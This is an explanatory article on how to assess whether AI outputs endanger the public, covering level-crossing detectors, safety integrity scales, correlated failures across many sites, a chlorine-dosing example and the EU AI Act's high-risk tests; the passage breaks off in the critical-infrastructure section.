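# AI outputs and public safety: how to judge the danger, and how regulators respond

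## What does it mean for an AI output to affect public safety?

An AI output is anything an artificial intelligence system produces for others to use, such as a forecast, a label on an image, a piece of advice or a command to a motor. An output affects public safety when an error in it can lead to death, injury, illness, damage or the loss of an essential service, and some of the people at risk never chose to use the system. Engineers faced this problem long before AI, in boilers, relays and signal boxes, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them. AI adds a component that infers its answers from data, so its makers cannot list in advance every input it will get wrong.

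### Kinds of output

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) sorts AI outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Two narrower kinds are also important in safety work. A classification is a prediction whose answer is a category, and a control command is a decision in a form that a machine can execute.

| Kind of output | Example | How it reaches the physical world |
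|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Tomorrow's electricity demand | An operator or a program plans around the number |
| Classification | "Clear" or "occupied" for a stretch of road | A fixed rule or a person acts on the label |
| Recommendation | Advice to admit a patient | A person accepts or rejects it |
| Text | A chatbot's answer about chest pain | A reader believes it and acts |
| Decision | A self-driving car's choice to change lane | Software carries it out without human intervention |
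| Control command | A signal to brake | A motor, valve or brake moves |

The European Commission notes that a recommendation becomes a decision as soon as a system applies it automatically. A company can therefore turn advice into action by changing a setting and leaving the model as it is. Predictions and text usually pass through more people than control commands do before they have a physical effect, which leaves more chances to catch an error. But a wrong forecast that controls no machine can still leave a grid short of power if operators schedule their generators by it.

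### From output to harm

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. On a strict reading, a wrong output is neither. The Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, points out that incorrect information cannot injure anyone directly and is one element in a chain of causes. If a screen shows the wrong dose of a drug and a nurse sets a pump to that dose, the output is the number on the screen and the use is setting the pump. The hazard is the overdose running into the patient's vein, and the harm occurs when the patient stops breathing.

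A hazard causes harm only if someone is exposed to it, a triggering event occurs, and the person does not escape in time. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and ISO/IEC count exposure, the triggering event and the chance of escape as part of the probability. They define safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and they warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which no product can offer. An output can therefore affect public safety if it could lead to harm. Whether the system is safe enough depends on how likely and how severe that harm would be.

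A safeguard is anything that can stop a wrong output from causing harm, and it can work at any link between the output and the harm. A second sensor or a second reader can catch the error before anyone uses the output. A limiter can block a command outside a permitted range before it creates a hazard. An emergency stop can act once the hazard exists. ISO/IEC rank safeguards by how far designers should rely on them: first a design that removes the hazard, then guards and protective devices, and last, information for users. They use this order because guards can fail or people can defeat them, and people do not always follow instructions.

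### A wrong "clear" at a level crossing

At a level crossing, a road crosses a railway at the same height. The European Union had around 96,000 of them in 2021, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026). A bridge or tunnel would remove the hazard but may cost too much on lines with little traffic, so railways use protective devices, such as a detector that checks whether the crossing is clear. Under Network Rail's *Signalling Design Handbook* (2011), an edition no longer in force, the entrance barriers at a crossing with such a detector came down first. The exit barriers followed only if the detector reported the crossing clear, and the signals could let a train through only if all the barriers were down and the detector still reported "Crossing Clear".

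The first British obstacle detectors at level crossings used radar together with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses (Rail Engineer, *Obstacle detection for level crossings*). *Rationale for the Development of an Intelligent Digital Level Crossing Protection System* (Sansyzbay, Bakhtiyarova and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for Kazakhstan that would use AI and machine vision for the job. The following case is invented but plausible.

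A railway fits a crossing with one camera and a neural network that labels each picture "clear" or "occupied". A car stalls between the barriers in heavy snow, which can obscure the edges of objects in the picture or cover the lens, and the network labels the picture "clear". That label is the output. The signalling equipment uses it immediately, lowering the exit barriers in front of the car and turning the signal green. The hazard is that a train now has permission to run over an occupied crossing. The harm would be a collision that kills the people in the car and, if the obstruction is large enough, derails the train.

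Some of the railway's ordinary safeguards would not help here. The interlocking, the logic that holds signals at red until certain conditions are met, would work as designed and let the signal turn green, because the false label meets the condition. Britain's rail regulator, the ORR, advises railways to fit train protection systems, which stop a train that passes a red signal. Such a system would not activate here because the signal is green.

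Other safeguards could prevent the collision. A heater could keep the lens free of snow. Radar copes with snow far better than a camera does and would probably detect the car, so a rule that both sensors must agree the crossing is clear would hold the signal at red. But Yan and Bengtsson warn that radar can overlook small objects and even children, so a second sensor helps most when it fails in different conditions from the first. They also suggest monitoring the weather and slowing trains when it is too poor for reliable detection, which would give a driver more chance of stopping in time. Once the signal is green and the train is at full speed, the main remaining safeguards are the driver's eyesight and brakes, the emergency telephone, and the willingness of the people in the car to get out and run.

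Even without snow, a network of this sort can miss an obstacle, because it cannot detect kinds of object that nobody labelled during its training. It might mistake a fallen load for empty road on a clear day. The opposite error is less dangerous: a single camera can mistake a shadow for an obstacle, in which case the signal stays red and the train waits. This still carries some risk, since the ORR lists long waits among the things that tempt people to weave around barriers.

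Equipment with no AI in it has already failed in much the same way. On 24 November 2019 the barriers at Norwich Road in Norfolk lifted while a passenger train was approaching at about 45 mph, according to *Near miss at Norwich Road level crossing, Norfolk, 24 November 2019*, the first notice from RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigators. The train was some 200 metres away, or about ten seconds from the road. Two vehicles crossed in front of it, and it reached the crossing less than half a second after the second vehicle was clear. RAIB's *Report 15/2020* (2020) traced the fault to dirt on the rails, partly from fallen leaves. The dirt spoiled the electrical contact with the train's wheels, so the equipment worked out the wrong position for the train. The barriers lifted because of that wrong output, which left the driver's emergency brake as one of the few remaining safeguards.

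### The user and the public

Simon French, then RAIB's chief inspector, said the equipment had put the drivers and the people on the train in deadly danger "through no fault of their own". They had not chosen the equipment and could not have inspected it. The user of a crossing detector is the railway, which bought it, has its documents and can switch it off. The public is everyone else the output can affect, including motorists, pedestrians and passengers.

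The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes one purpose of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 as protecting people other than those at work from the risks that work creates. ISO/IEC likewise tell designers to identify "others affected by the product" as well as its users. The distinction between users and others matters in practice because instructions and training reach only users. A railway can teach its signallers what a detector misses in snow, but it cannot teach every motorist who will drive over the crossing, so the motorists' safety has to depend almost entirely on design and protective devices.

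Consent also matters. A user who accepts a risk normally gets something for it and can stop, while the public may bear the risk with no benefit and no way to opt out. After the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the regulator publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate. He added, in a passage the HSE later quoted, that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

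It is not always clear who has accepted the risk of an AI output and who is a member of the public exposed to it. A passenger in a driverless taxi chose the ride, unlike the cyclist beside it, but neither can examine the software. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain is both a user and a member of the public. Opening an app shows only limited acceptance of its risks, and it seems wrong to treat it like a railway's decision to install a detector after months of trials. Acceptance should count for more where the person could have known the risk and had some control over it.

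### One person, many people, an essential service

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. They list injury to a person or to groups, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Violations of rights can be grave without endangering anyone physically, and they mostly belong to a different debate. The rest is the stuff of public safety. (Perset and Aranda use "AI hazard" more loosely than engineers use "hazard": it covers any event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident, near misses included.)

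One death is enough to make an output a public safety matter, because the system that missed one pedestrian will encounter others. Harm to many people at once also raises societal concerns. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* quotes the HSE's position that regulation must address "both the individual risks and societal concerns" that a hazard creates. Fifty deaths in one derailment lead to an inquiry and may close a line, unlike fifty deaths in separate road crashes. Scattered harm is easier to miss, as when a triage tool wrongly sends home one patient a month from each of a hundred hospitals. Perset and Aranda allow for this, noting that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

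Loss of an essential service harms people indirectly. For example, a bad forecast contributes to a power cut, and a patient's home ventilator stops when its battery runs out. The patient had no contact with the forecast or with anyone who used it. Perset and Aranda treat the AI disaster as the most severe kind of event, one that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

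### Why the setting decides

The same network, with the same error rate, can be more or less dangerous depending on what acts on its output and what other safeguards protect people from an error. At the invented crossing, the label "clear" turns a signal green. If a road planner used that label to estimate traffic, an error would only make a statistic less accurate. In Machida, a city in Tokyo, the railway company Odakyu has tested AI on the pictures from ordinary crossing cameras, and Global Railway Review's *Improving rail crossing safety with artificial intelligence* presents such analysis as an extra level of safety on top of existing systems. A false "clear" there would leave the older systems in place, at least until staff began to rely on the new one.

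Regulators also consider how AI is used. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission bases classification on the provider's intended use, including its specific context and conditions. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) explains that the test in US federal policy is whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects.

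A judgement that an AI output is harmless holds only for the setting in which it was made. Some weaknesses do belong to the model itself. A network that fails in snow will do so wherever it is installed, and tests of the model alone can show how often. But those tests cannot show what an error will do, and they may not even settle what counts as an error, because national authorities set different thresholds for the size of obstacle that a detector must report. Settings can also change while the equipment stays the same. At Norwich Road, new trains whose wheels ran on a narrower band of the rail exposed a weakness in equipment that had been in use for several years.

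### Transport, energy and health

A critical domain is a field in which wrong outputs can quickly lead to serious harm and people cannot easily opt out. There is no single agreed list. Perset and Aranda note that in some jurisdictions critical infrastructure commonly includes financial and electoral systems. The case for including transport, energy and health is physical. Vehicles are heavy and fast, and they move among people who have only seconds to get out of the way. Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and a failure spreads well beyond the grid because hospitals, water pumps and telephones depend on power. In health care, many people are already in danger when they ask for help, and false reassurance can hurt them just by delaying care.

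An AI system's domain is a reason to look closely, but it does not settle whether the system's outputs affect public safety. Software that allots a hospital's parking spaces is used in health care but endangers hardly anyone. Some administrative software can lead to harm. Langevin describes a planned test in Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, that would use AI to speed up prior authorisation, an insurer's check before it agrees to pay for a treatment. If the model wrongly flags a request as suspicious, a patient may wait for a drug they need or go without it.

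## Which features of an output show that it can endanger the public?

The harm an error can do depends on the setting, so anyone judging an output has to describe its setting in some detail. Seven features cover most of what matters: the severity of the worst credible harm, the number of people exposed, the output's influence on the action taken, the time left to correct an error, the reversibility of the harm, the ease of detecting an error, and the independence of the safeguards. Engineers and medical regulators have built several of these into graded scales, but no scale covers all seven.

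### The seven features

The worst credible harm is the most serious outcome that a plausible chain of events could produce. If an AI system wrongly reports that a level crossing is clear, that outcome is a derailment with many deaths. The harm has to be credible because almost any output could kill somebody with enough bad luck. Analysts start from the worst case because an average over thousands of harmless errors would hide a fatal one.

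The number of people exposed depends on how many people one error can reach and on how many copies of the system can make that error. A wrong setting on an infusion pump reaches one patient, but the same software may run in every hospital in a country. *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) warns that software is easy to copy and that the copies often spread beyond the manufacturer's control. This framework comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators.

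An output can be anything from background information to a command, and its official role can be misleading about how much influence it has. If staff accept an "advisory" dose 99 times in 100, the advice has nearly the influence of a command. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. IMDRF lists the user's reliance on the output among the factors that can raise or lower the danger to patients.

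Whether the time left to correct an error is enough depends on how much time people need. A report for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, on systems that keep a car in its lane cites a study in which inattentive drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning. Other studies in the report suggest that drivers take closer to ten seconds to return their attention to the road. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and about 280 metres in ten.

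Whether harm can be reversed is separate from how quickly it happens. If an output misses a tumour, someone may have months to notice the error, but the patient cannot recover the lost months of treatment. A signal wrongly held at red stops a train at once, but the delay ends when a signaller clears the line. Repairing a system does not always undo the harm to people. Engineers can restore power after a blackout, but that does not help a patient whose ventilator has already stopped.

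Errors are easiest to detect when they look different from normal operation. For example, a system that wrongly reports a rail crossing as occupied holds up a train, which soon leads someone to ask why, but a wrong report that the crossing is clear looks the same as a correct one until the train arrives. Urgency also makes errors harder to detect because, as IMDRF warns, users may be less able to reflect on the software's output when time is critical.

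Safeguards are independent if they fail for different reasons. Take a shut-off valve that develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 50 years on average, and that engineers test once a year. A fault will on average have been present for half a year when they find it, so the valve is out of action about 1% of the time. The 61508 Association (2024), a group that promotes the safety standard IEC 61508, sets out the standard's formula for two such devices, either of which is enough to prevent harm. Without the terms for repair time and for faults that the equipment detects by itself, the chance that both are out of action is roughly

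((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults, T is the time between tests, and β is the share of faults that disable both devices at once. Here λT is 0.02. If the valves share no faults, the chance is about 1 in 7,500, which is 75 times better than one valve. If they share a tenth of their faults, it is about 1 in 900, only nine times better, and about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the shared faults.

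The worst credible harm, the number of people exposed and reversibility describe how bad the harm would be. Influence, time, detection and independence describe how likely an error is to cause that harm. Adding these features up like points would be a mistake, because the importance of one can depend on another. For example, the other features matter little if the worst credible harm is a late parcel. When the worst credible harm is a derailment, an error that is easy to detect is still dangerous if there is no time to act.

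### Cars: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, meaning the part of safety that depends on electronic equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Engineers list the ways a function could fail, consider each failure in a range of driving situations, and grade the result on three scales. The NHTSA report reproduces these scales.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
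|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

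Exposure here means how often the dangerous driving situation arises, not how many people are at risk. Controllability is the ability of the driver, or of others nearby, to avoid the harm by reacting in time, so it depends on both detecting the danger and having enough time left to respond. The grades for severity, exposure and controllability together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or a rating of QM. Level D requires the most rigorous development, while QM means that ordinary quality management is enough.

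| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The sum of the three class numbers gives the same result as the table: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A and anything lower is QM. A failure that could kill can therefore be rated QM if the situation is very rare and the driver can easily cope. Fatal injury is the top severity class, so a fault that could kill one person gets the same severity grade as one that could kill a coach full of people.

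The lane-keeping study shows how much the danger depends on the driver. Analysts at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, graded five hazards, including too little steering and a faulty handover to the driver. Where the car's design kept the driver attentive, the grades ranged from B to D. Where the design let the driver's attention wander, and at every higher level of automation, all five hazards were graded D. For cars that need no driver in at least some conditions, the analysts found no clear guidance on controllability in ISO 26262. They assumed the worst class because such a car may have no steering wheel.

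### Industrial equipment: IEC 61508

IEC 61508, from which ISO 26262 derives, is the general standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions. A safety function is a task meant to prevent or limit harm, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a range of failure probabilities ten times lower than the level below.

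| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, defines low demand as at most one demand a year in its guide to safety integrity levels (SILs). An emergency valve may go unused for years, so engineers judge it by whether it works when needed. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is*, engineers can calculate the highest acceptable probability of failure from the rate of dangerous events they can tolerate and the rate of demands. If a plant needs its valve once a year and can tolerate one dangerous event in 500 years, the valve may fail at most once in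 500 demands, which falls within SIL 2. When a function is in constant use, its failure is itself the dangerous event, so engineers count failures per hour.

Judged only on their probability of failure, the pair of shut-off valves described earlier would reach SIL 3 if they shared no faults and SIL 2 if a tenth of their faults were shared. The SIL limits also apply to the whole chain from sensor to valve. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, tells engineers to add up the hourly failure rates of all the parts. A learned model anywhere in the chain would add to that total, but no one can say by how much.

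*Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, an article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, describes SILs as one-dimensional because they involve only the probability of failure, while the levels for cars involve three variables. Severity still affects SILs through the earlier decision about how rare a dangerous event has to be. IEC 61508 leaves that decision to each industry, according to the draft scope of its next edition on the page *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* from BSI, Britain's standards body.

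### Medical software: the IMDRF matrix

The regulators' forum's 2014 framework covers software for medical purposes that is not part of a hardware device. It sorts the software by the patient's condition and by how significant its information is to the medical decision, without considering the probability of failure. Category IV is for software with the highest impact.

| What the information is for | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
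|---|---|---|---|
| To treat or diagnose | IV | III | II |
| To drive clinical management | III | II | I |
| To inform clinical management | II | I | I |

Information "to treat or diagnose" leads to action immediately or soon. Information that "drives" management guides the next test or treatment, as in triage. Information that only "informs" management does not trigger prompt action. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. In a serious condition, errors can lead to needless procedures or lasting damage, but there is normally time to spot the errors. A non-serious condition changes slowly and needs only minor treatment.

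IMDRF puts software that reads brain scans in acute stroke in category IV, because doctors must quickly tell a blocked vessel from a bleeding one before they choose a treatment. Two examples about skin lesions show how the category depends on the software's influence on the diagnosis. Software that identifies a lesion as malignant or benign is in category IV, while software that supplies pictures and measurements for a clinician to use alongside other evidence is in category III.

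Some of IMDRF's placements are debatable. A program that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients is only in category II because IMDRF considers the treatment not normally time-critical, but too much insulin can kill within hours. IMDRF also says that a serious condition should count as critical when lay people use the software without professional support, which would move the program up to category III for patients managing alone. IMDRF lists the ability to detect a wrong output among the influences on safety, but neither that ability nor the number of copies in use directly changes a product's category.

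The forum intended the matrix to provide a common vocabulary, not to replace national classifications. It still appears on the US regulator's website, in FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*. A longer follow-up from IMDRF (2025) links features of software to particular risks. According to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff, the forum warned that its considerations are not a checklist and reminded readers to revisit the risks as software changes.

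### One model in 10,000 places

A correlated failure is the same error occurring in many places at once because they all use the same model. It can turn a tolerable error rate into a disaster, but none of the three scales has a grade for it.

Suppose that 10,000 sites each use one output a day, and that each output has a 0.001 chance of being dangerously wrong. The expected number of errors is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 a day, whether or not the errors are related. If the sites err independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3. Most days have between 4 and 16 errors, and the chance of 30 or more in a day is about one in four million. If the errors are fully shared, all 10,000 sites are wrong on one day in 1,000, on average, and all are right on the other days, so the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 316.

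Emergency services can probably cope with ten scattered accidents a day, but not with 10,000 at once from a shared error. Shared errors also give less warning. Ten errors a day would reveal the problem within a week, whereas a fully shared error has a 69% chance of not appearing in the first year.

Real systems fall between these extremes, because sites that share a model rarely receive identical inputs. With N sites and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent errors. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation in this example from about 3 to about 32. Updates can suddenly raise the correlation. IMDRF notes that software makers deliver them by "mass and rapid distribution", so one bad update can introduce the same new error at every site within hours.

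### The cost of proof

All of this assumes that somebody knows the error rate, and showing that a rate is low takes surprisingly many trials. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, that chance must be no more than 0.05, so testers need at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) trials without a failure, which is about 3/p when p is small.

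To show that a failure rate is below 0.001, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials with no failures. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. For a function in continuous use, showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, takes 30 million hours without a failure. That is about 3,400 years for one machine, or 3.4 years for a thousand machines. (The same arithmetic is why road tests alone would need hundreds of millions of miles to show that self-driving cars kill less often than human drivers.)

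These numbers hold only if the trials resemble real use. If a crossing detector passes 3,000 trials in summer, the results reveal very little about how it performs in snow. Inputs also drift after testing ends, as cameras age, rivers change and people adapt to the system. Proving something about one version of a model also doesn't prove it about the next. If a plant uses one recommendation an hour and its supplier updates the model every month, each version completes only about 730 trials. Even a perfect record would then show only that the error rate is below about 0.4%. Developers can usefully rerun old cases on each new version, but those cases cover only conditions that have already occurred.

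Correlated failure also weakens the evidence. If a supplier's 10,000 installations all receive similar inputs one morning, the 3,000 trials it might hope to collect in that time would be closer to a single trial.

### A waterworks with and without a limiter

A hypothetical waterworks takes water from a river and supplies 400,000 people. Every hour, an AI model recommends a chlorine dose based on the river's flow, temperature and cloudiness and the reading from a chlorine analyser, and software sets the pump to that dose. The treated water spends about six hours in a tank before it reaches the first homes. After a storm, the river carries more organic matter, which uses up chlorine, so the water needs a higher dose. The training data included few storms, and about once a year the model recommends a dose too low to make the water safe.

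Too much chlorine can also harm people, but they can often smell or taste it, whereas water with too little may seem normal. In Walkerton, Ontario, in 2000, manure contaminated a town well whose water did not receive enough chlorine. Seven people died and more than 2,000 fell ill.

The waterworks has an independent limiter, a simple controller with its own analyser. If the chlorine remaining in the water falls below a fixed minimum, the limiter raises the dose to a preset level and shuts the valve between the tank and the city. The limiter has to measure the remaining chlorine, not just check that the dose is within a fixed range, because two milligrams per litre may be ample on a dry day and far too little after a storm.

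| Feature | With the independent limiter | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst credible harm | A fatal outbreak, if the limiter fails too | A fatal outbreak |
| People exposed | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Influence on the action | The model sets the dose, but the limiter can overrule it | The model sets the dose |
| Time left to correct | Six hours, and the limiter needs minutes | Six hours, if somebody notices |
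| Reversibility | Staff can treat or drain the water in the tank | Nobody can take back water that people have drunk |
| Ease of detection | A separate analyser sounds an alarm | The first sign may be sick people, days later |
| Independence of safeguards | Separate analyser, controller and valve | The only alarm uses the same analyser as the model |

Suppose the city can tolerate one dangerous release of water in 500 years. The model makes one bad recommendation a year, so the limiter may fail at most once in 500 demands, which falls within SIL 2. By the 3/p rule, 1,500 simulated demands without a failure would support that figure. Running them on a test rig at one a minute would take 25 hours. The simulated demands would not show how the valve behaves after five years of corrosion, so engineers would also use failure data and regular tests.

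If there is no limiter and staff don't catch bad doses, the model misses the target by a factor of 500. A much better model might meet the target, but proving that by operating the plant would take 1,500 years without a bad dose.

The limiter provides less protection if it shares an analyser with the model. Suppose the builders connect both to the same analyser to save money, and one bad dose in ten occurs because that analyser reads too high. In those cases the limiter also receives a reading that shows plenty of chlorine, so it does nothing. Dangerous releases would then occur about once in ten years instead of once in 500, although the plant's drawings would still show a limiter.

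Even an independent limiter does not make the model's output harmless. If an update led to ten bad doses a year instead of one, dangerous releases would occur about once in 50 years, even with the limiter in perfect order. At the original rate of one bad dose a year, 500 cities using the same design would have about one dangerous release a year between them, perhaps several at once if a storm crossed the whole region. Still, the strictest requirements in this plant belong on the limiter, which is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

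### Do the scales fit systems that learn?

A common objection is that engineers designed these scales, especially IEC 61508's failure bands, for hardware that fails at random. Relays wear out, and a manufacturer can count how many do so each year. A learned model has built-in faults, which engineers call systematic, and it goes wrong whenever an input triggers one. The failure rate of the waterworks model therefore depends on the weather as much as on the model.

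Ordinary software has systematic faults too, and IEC 61508 deals with them by prescribing careful methods of specification, review and testing. Those methods work best when someone can write down what each part of a program should do and check the code against it, which nobody can do for the millions of numbers inside a neural network. A learned system can also cause a hazard when nothing is broken. For example, a working camera and network can miss a pedestrian in fog. Slides by Simkin (2021) explain that a separate standard for cars, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance.

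This is a strong objection to giving a neural network a SIL as if it were a relay. It is a much weaker objection to using the scales to decide how much protection a setting needs, because a pedestrian the system fails to detect is in the same danger whichever component was at fault.

Standards writers have largely accepted the objection. A proposal on BSI's website states that the existing general standards "do not comprehensively address requirements for AI safety-critical systems". The first detailed response was ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, published in January 2024. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without requiring them. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control. The waterworks limiter is an example of the last type.

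The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, and nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for Class III. The draft scope of the third edition of IEC 61508, on BSI's page, builds on this division. The standard would apply to Class I software and, together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to Class II software. For Class III, the draft says only that SILs can apply to the hardware that runs the software. A designer would therefore have no recognised way under IEC 61508 to use a Class III network as the safety function, and would have good reason to put a conventional limiter around it.

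TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is still in development. It is to contain actual requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to an ISO/IEC project status page. The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along, and voting on its Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's project record (2026). The 2010 edition remains in use for now, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for its replacement. Part 2 of the new edition will add requirements on common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards.

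For road vehicles, the relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers random hardware errors and systematic errors, and adds "output insufficiencies", where a model gives a bad answer even though everything works as built. Carmakers are to use evidence about the AI system's properties to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. This suits learned systems better than a single failure rate does, but it leaves more to the reviewer's judgement. The document is a publicly available specification, which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. In October 2026 ISO registered a project for a full standard on AI safety in road vehicles, ISO 8800-2. ISO 26262 is also under revision, and a draft of its Part 8 was out for ballot that month.

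## When does European law treat an AI system as a safety matter?

The European Union's AI Act mostly classifies AI systems as either high-risk or not, whereas engineers grade danger in levels. The Act permits high-risk systems but imposes strict duties on them, such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 6, a system can qualify as high-risk if it is part of a product already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or if it has a use listed in Annex III. Those uses range from protecting a power grid to marking exams.

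The provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, classifies the system first, and national authorities supervise that classification. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines to help both, with examples from each area. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Products: purpose and failure

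Annex I lists laws that cover products such as lifts, toys, machinery, medical devices, gas appliances, pressure equipment, cars and aircraft. An AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of one of these products, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must require an outside safety check, which the Act calls a third-party conformity assessment.

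A component can qualify as a safety component if it has a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It can also qualify if its failure may endanger people or property, whatever the provider built it to do. The European Commission compares the two tests roughly as follows.

| | Purpose test | Failure test |
|---|---|---|
| What matters | What the provider intends the system to do | What happens if the system goes wrong |
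| Main evidence | Instructions, technical documents, sales material | The system's design and an analysis of how it can fail |
| Provider's control over the answer | High | Lower |

The draft's examples show why the Act needs both tests.

| System | Safety purpose? | Dangerous if it fails? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near | Yes | Yes | Yes |
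| Optimiser that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently | No | Yes, if a fault could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion | Yes, in that design |
| Scheduler that fits heating to a household's habits | No | No, only discomfort or higher bills | No |
| Control of lift doors, sold as a way to run lifts efficiently | No | Yes, the doors could injure someone | Yes |
| Lane assistance, sold as a convenience | No | Yes, the car could steer into a collision | Yes |

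If the purpose test were the only one, a carmaker could avoid the rules by marketing lane assistance as a comfort feature. The failure test prevents that, and its result also depends on the rest of the product. The gas optimiser is a safety component only if the appliance's design lets the optimiser's errors become dangerous. If a separate device reliably cut off the gas before carbon monoxide could build up, the optimiser would probably fall outside the definition. The heating scheduler, in contrast, could fall within it in some homes. The European Commission says a smart thermostat becomes a safety component if its failure could endanger someone's health rather than just cause discomfort, as it might in the home of a frail person in winter.

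The European Commission's draft counts missed detections, false alarms, late answers and gradual drift as failures, so a network that misses a pedestrian in fog has failed in the legal sense even if nothing in it is broken. The danger has to be more than a theoretical possibility, but the draft sets no threshold of probability or severity. Under the AI Act, a system that could let a door bruise a passenger's arm and one that could make a car swerve into traffic are both safety components, although ISO 26262 would give the first a much lower severity class.

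### The outside check

EU product laws offer manufacturers several procedures for showing that a product is safe. In the simplest, called module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. Most of the others involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products. Some laws allow self-checking only if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance.

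The European Commission counts that last arrangement as meeting the condition, because the law still demands extra scrutiny of the product. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid high-risk status by choosing to check its own work against standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms that such a manufacturer can still do without a notified body, provided it also applies standards or common specifications covering the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems.

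The condition leaves out some components that could hurt people. The EU's law on radio equipment, which covers many devices with a wireless connection, lets manufacturers assess safety themselves even if they don't follow harmonised standards. A smart thermostat regulated only by that law could be a safety component and still not be high-risk. Requiring an outside check solely for radio interference would not change this, because under the EU's amendment only checks that concern health or safety count.

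### Critical infrastructure: a narrower test

Annex III covers eight areas, and most of them, such as policing, education and employment, mainly concern people's rights. The area closest to physical safety is critical infrastructure, which the Act includes because a failure there could endanger life and health on a large scale. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

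- The provider intends it as a safety component.
- It helps manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- Its deployer, the organisation that uses it, is one that a national government has designated as a critical entity.

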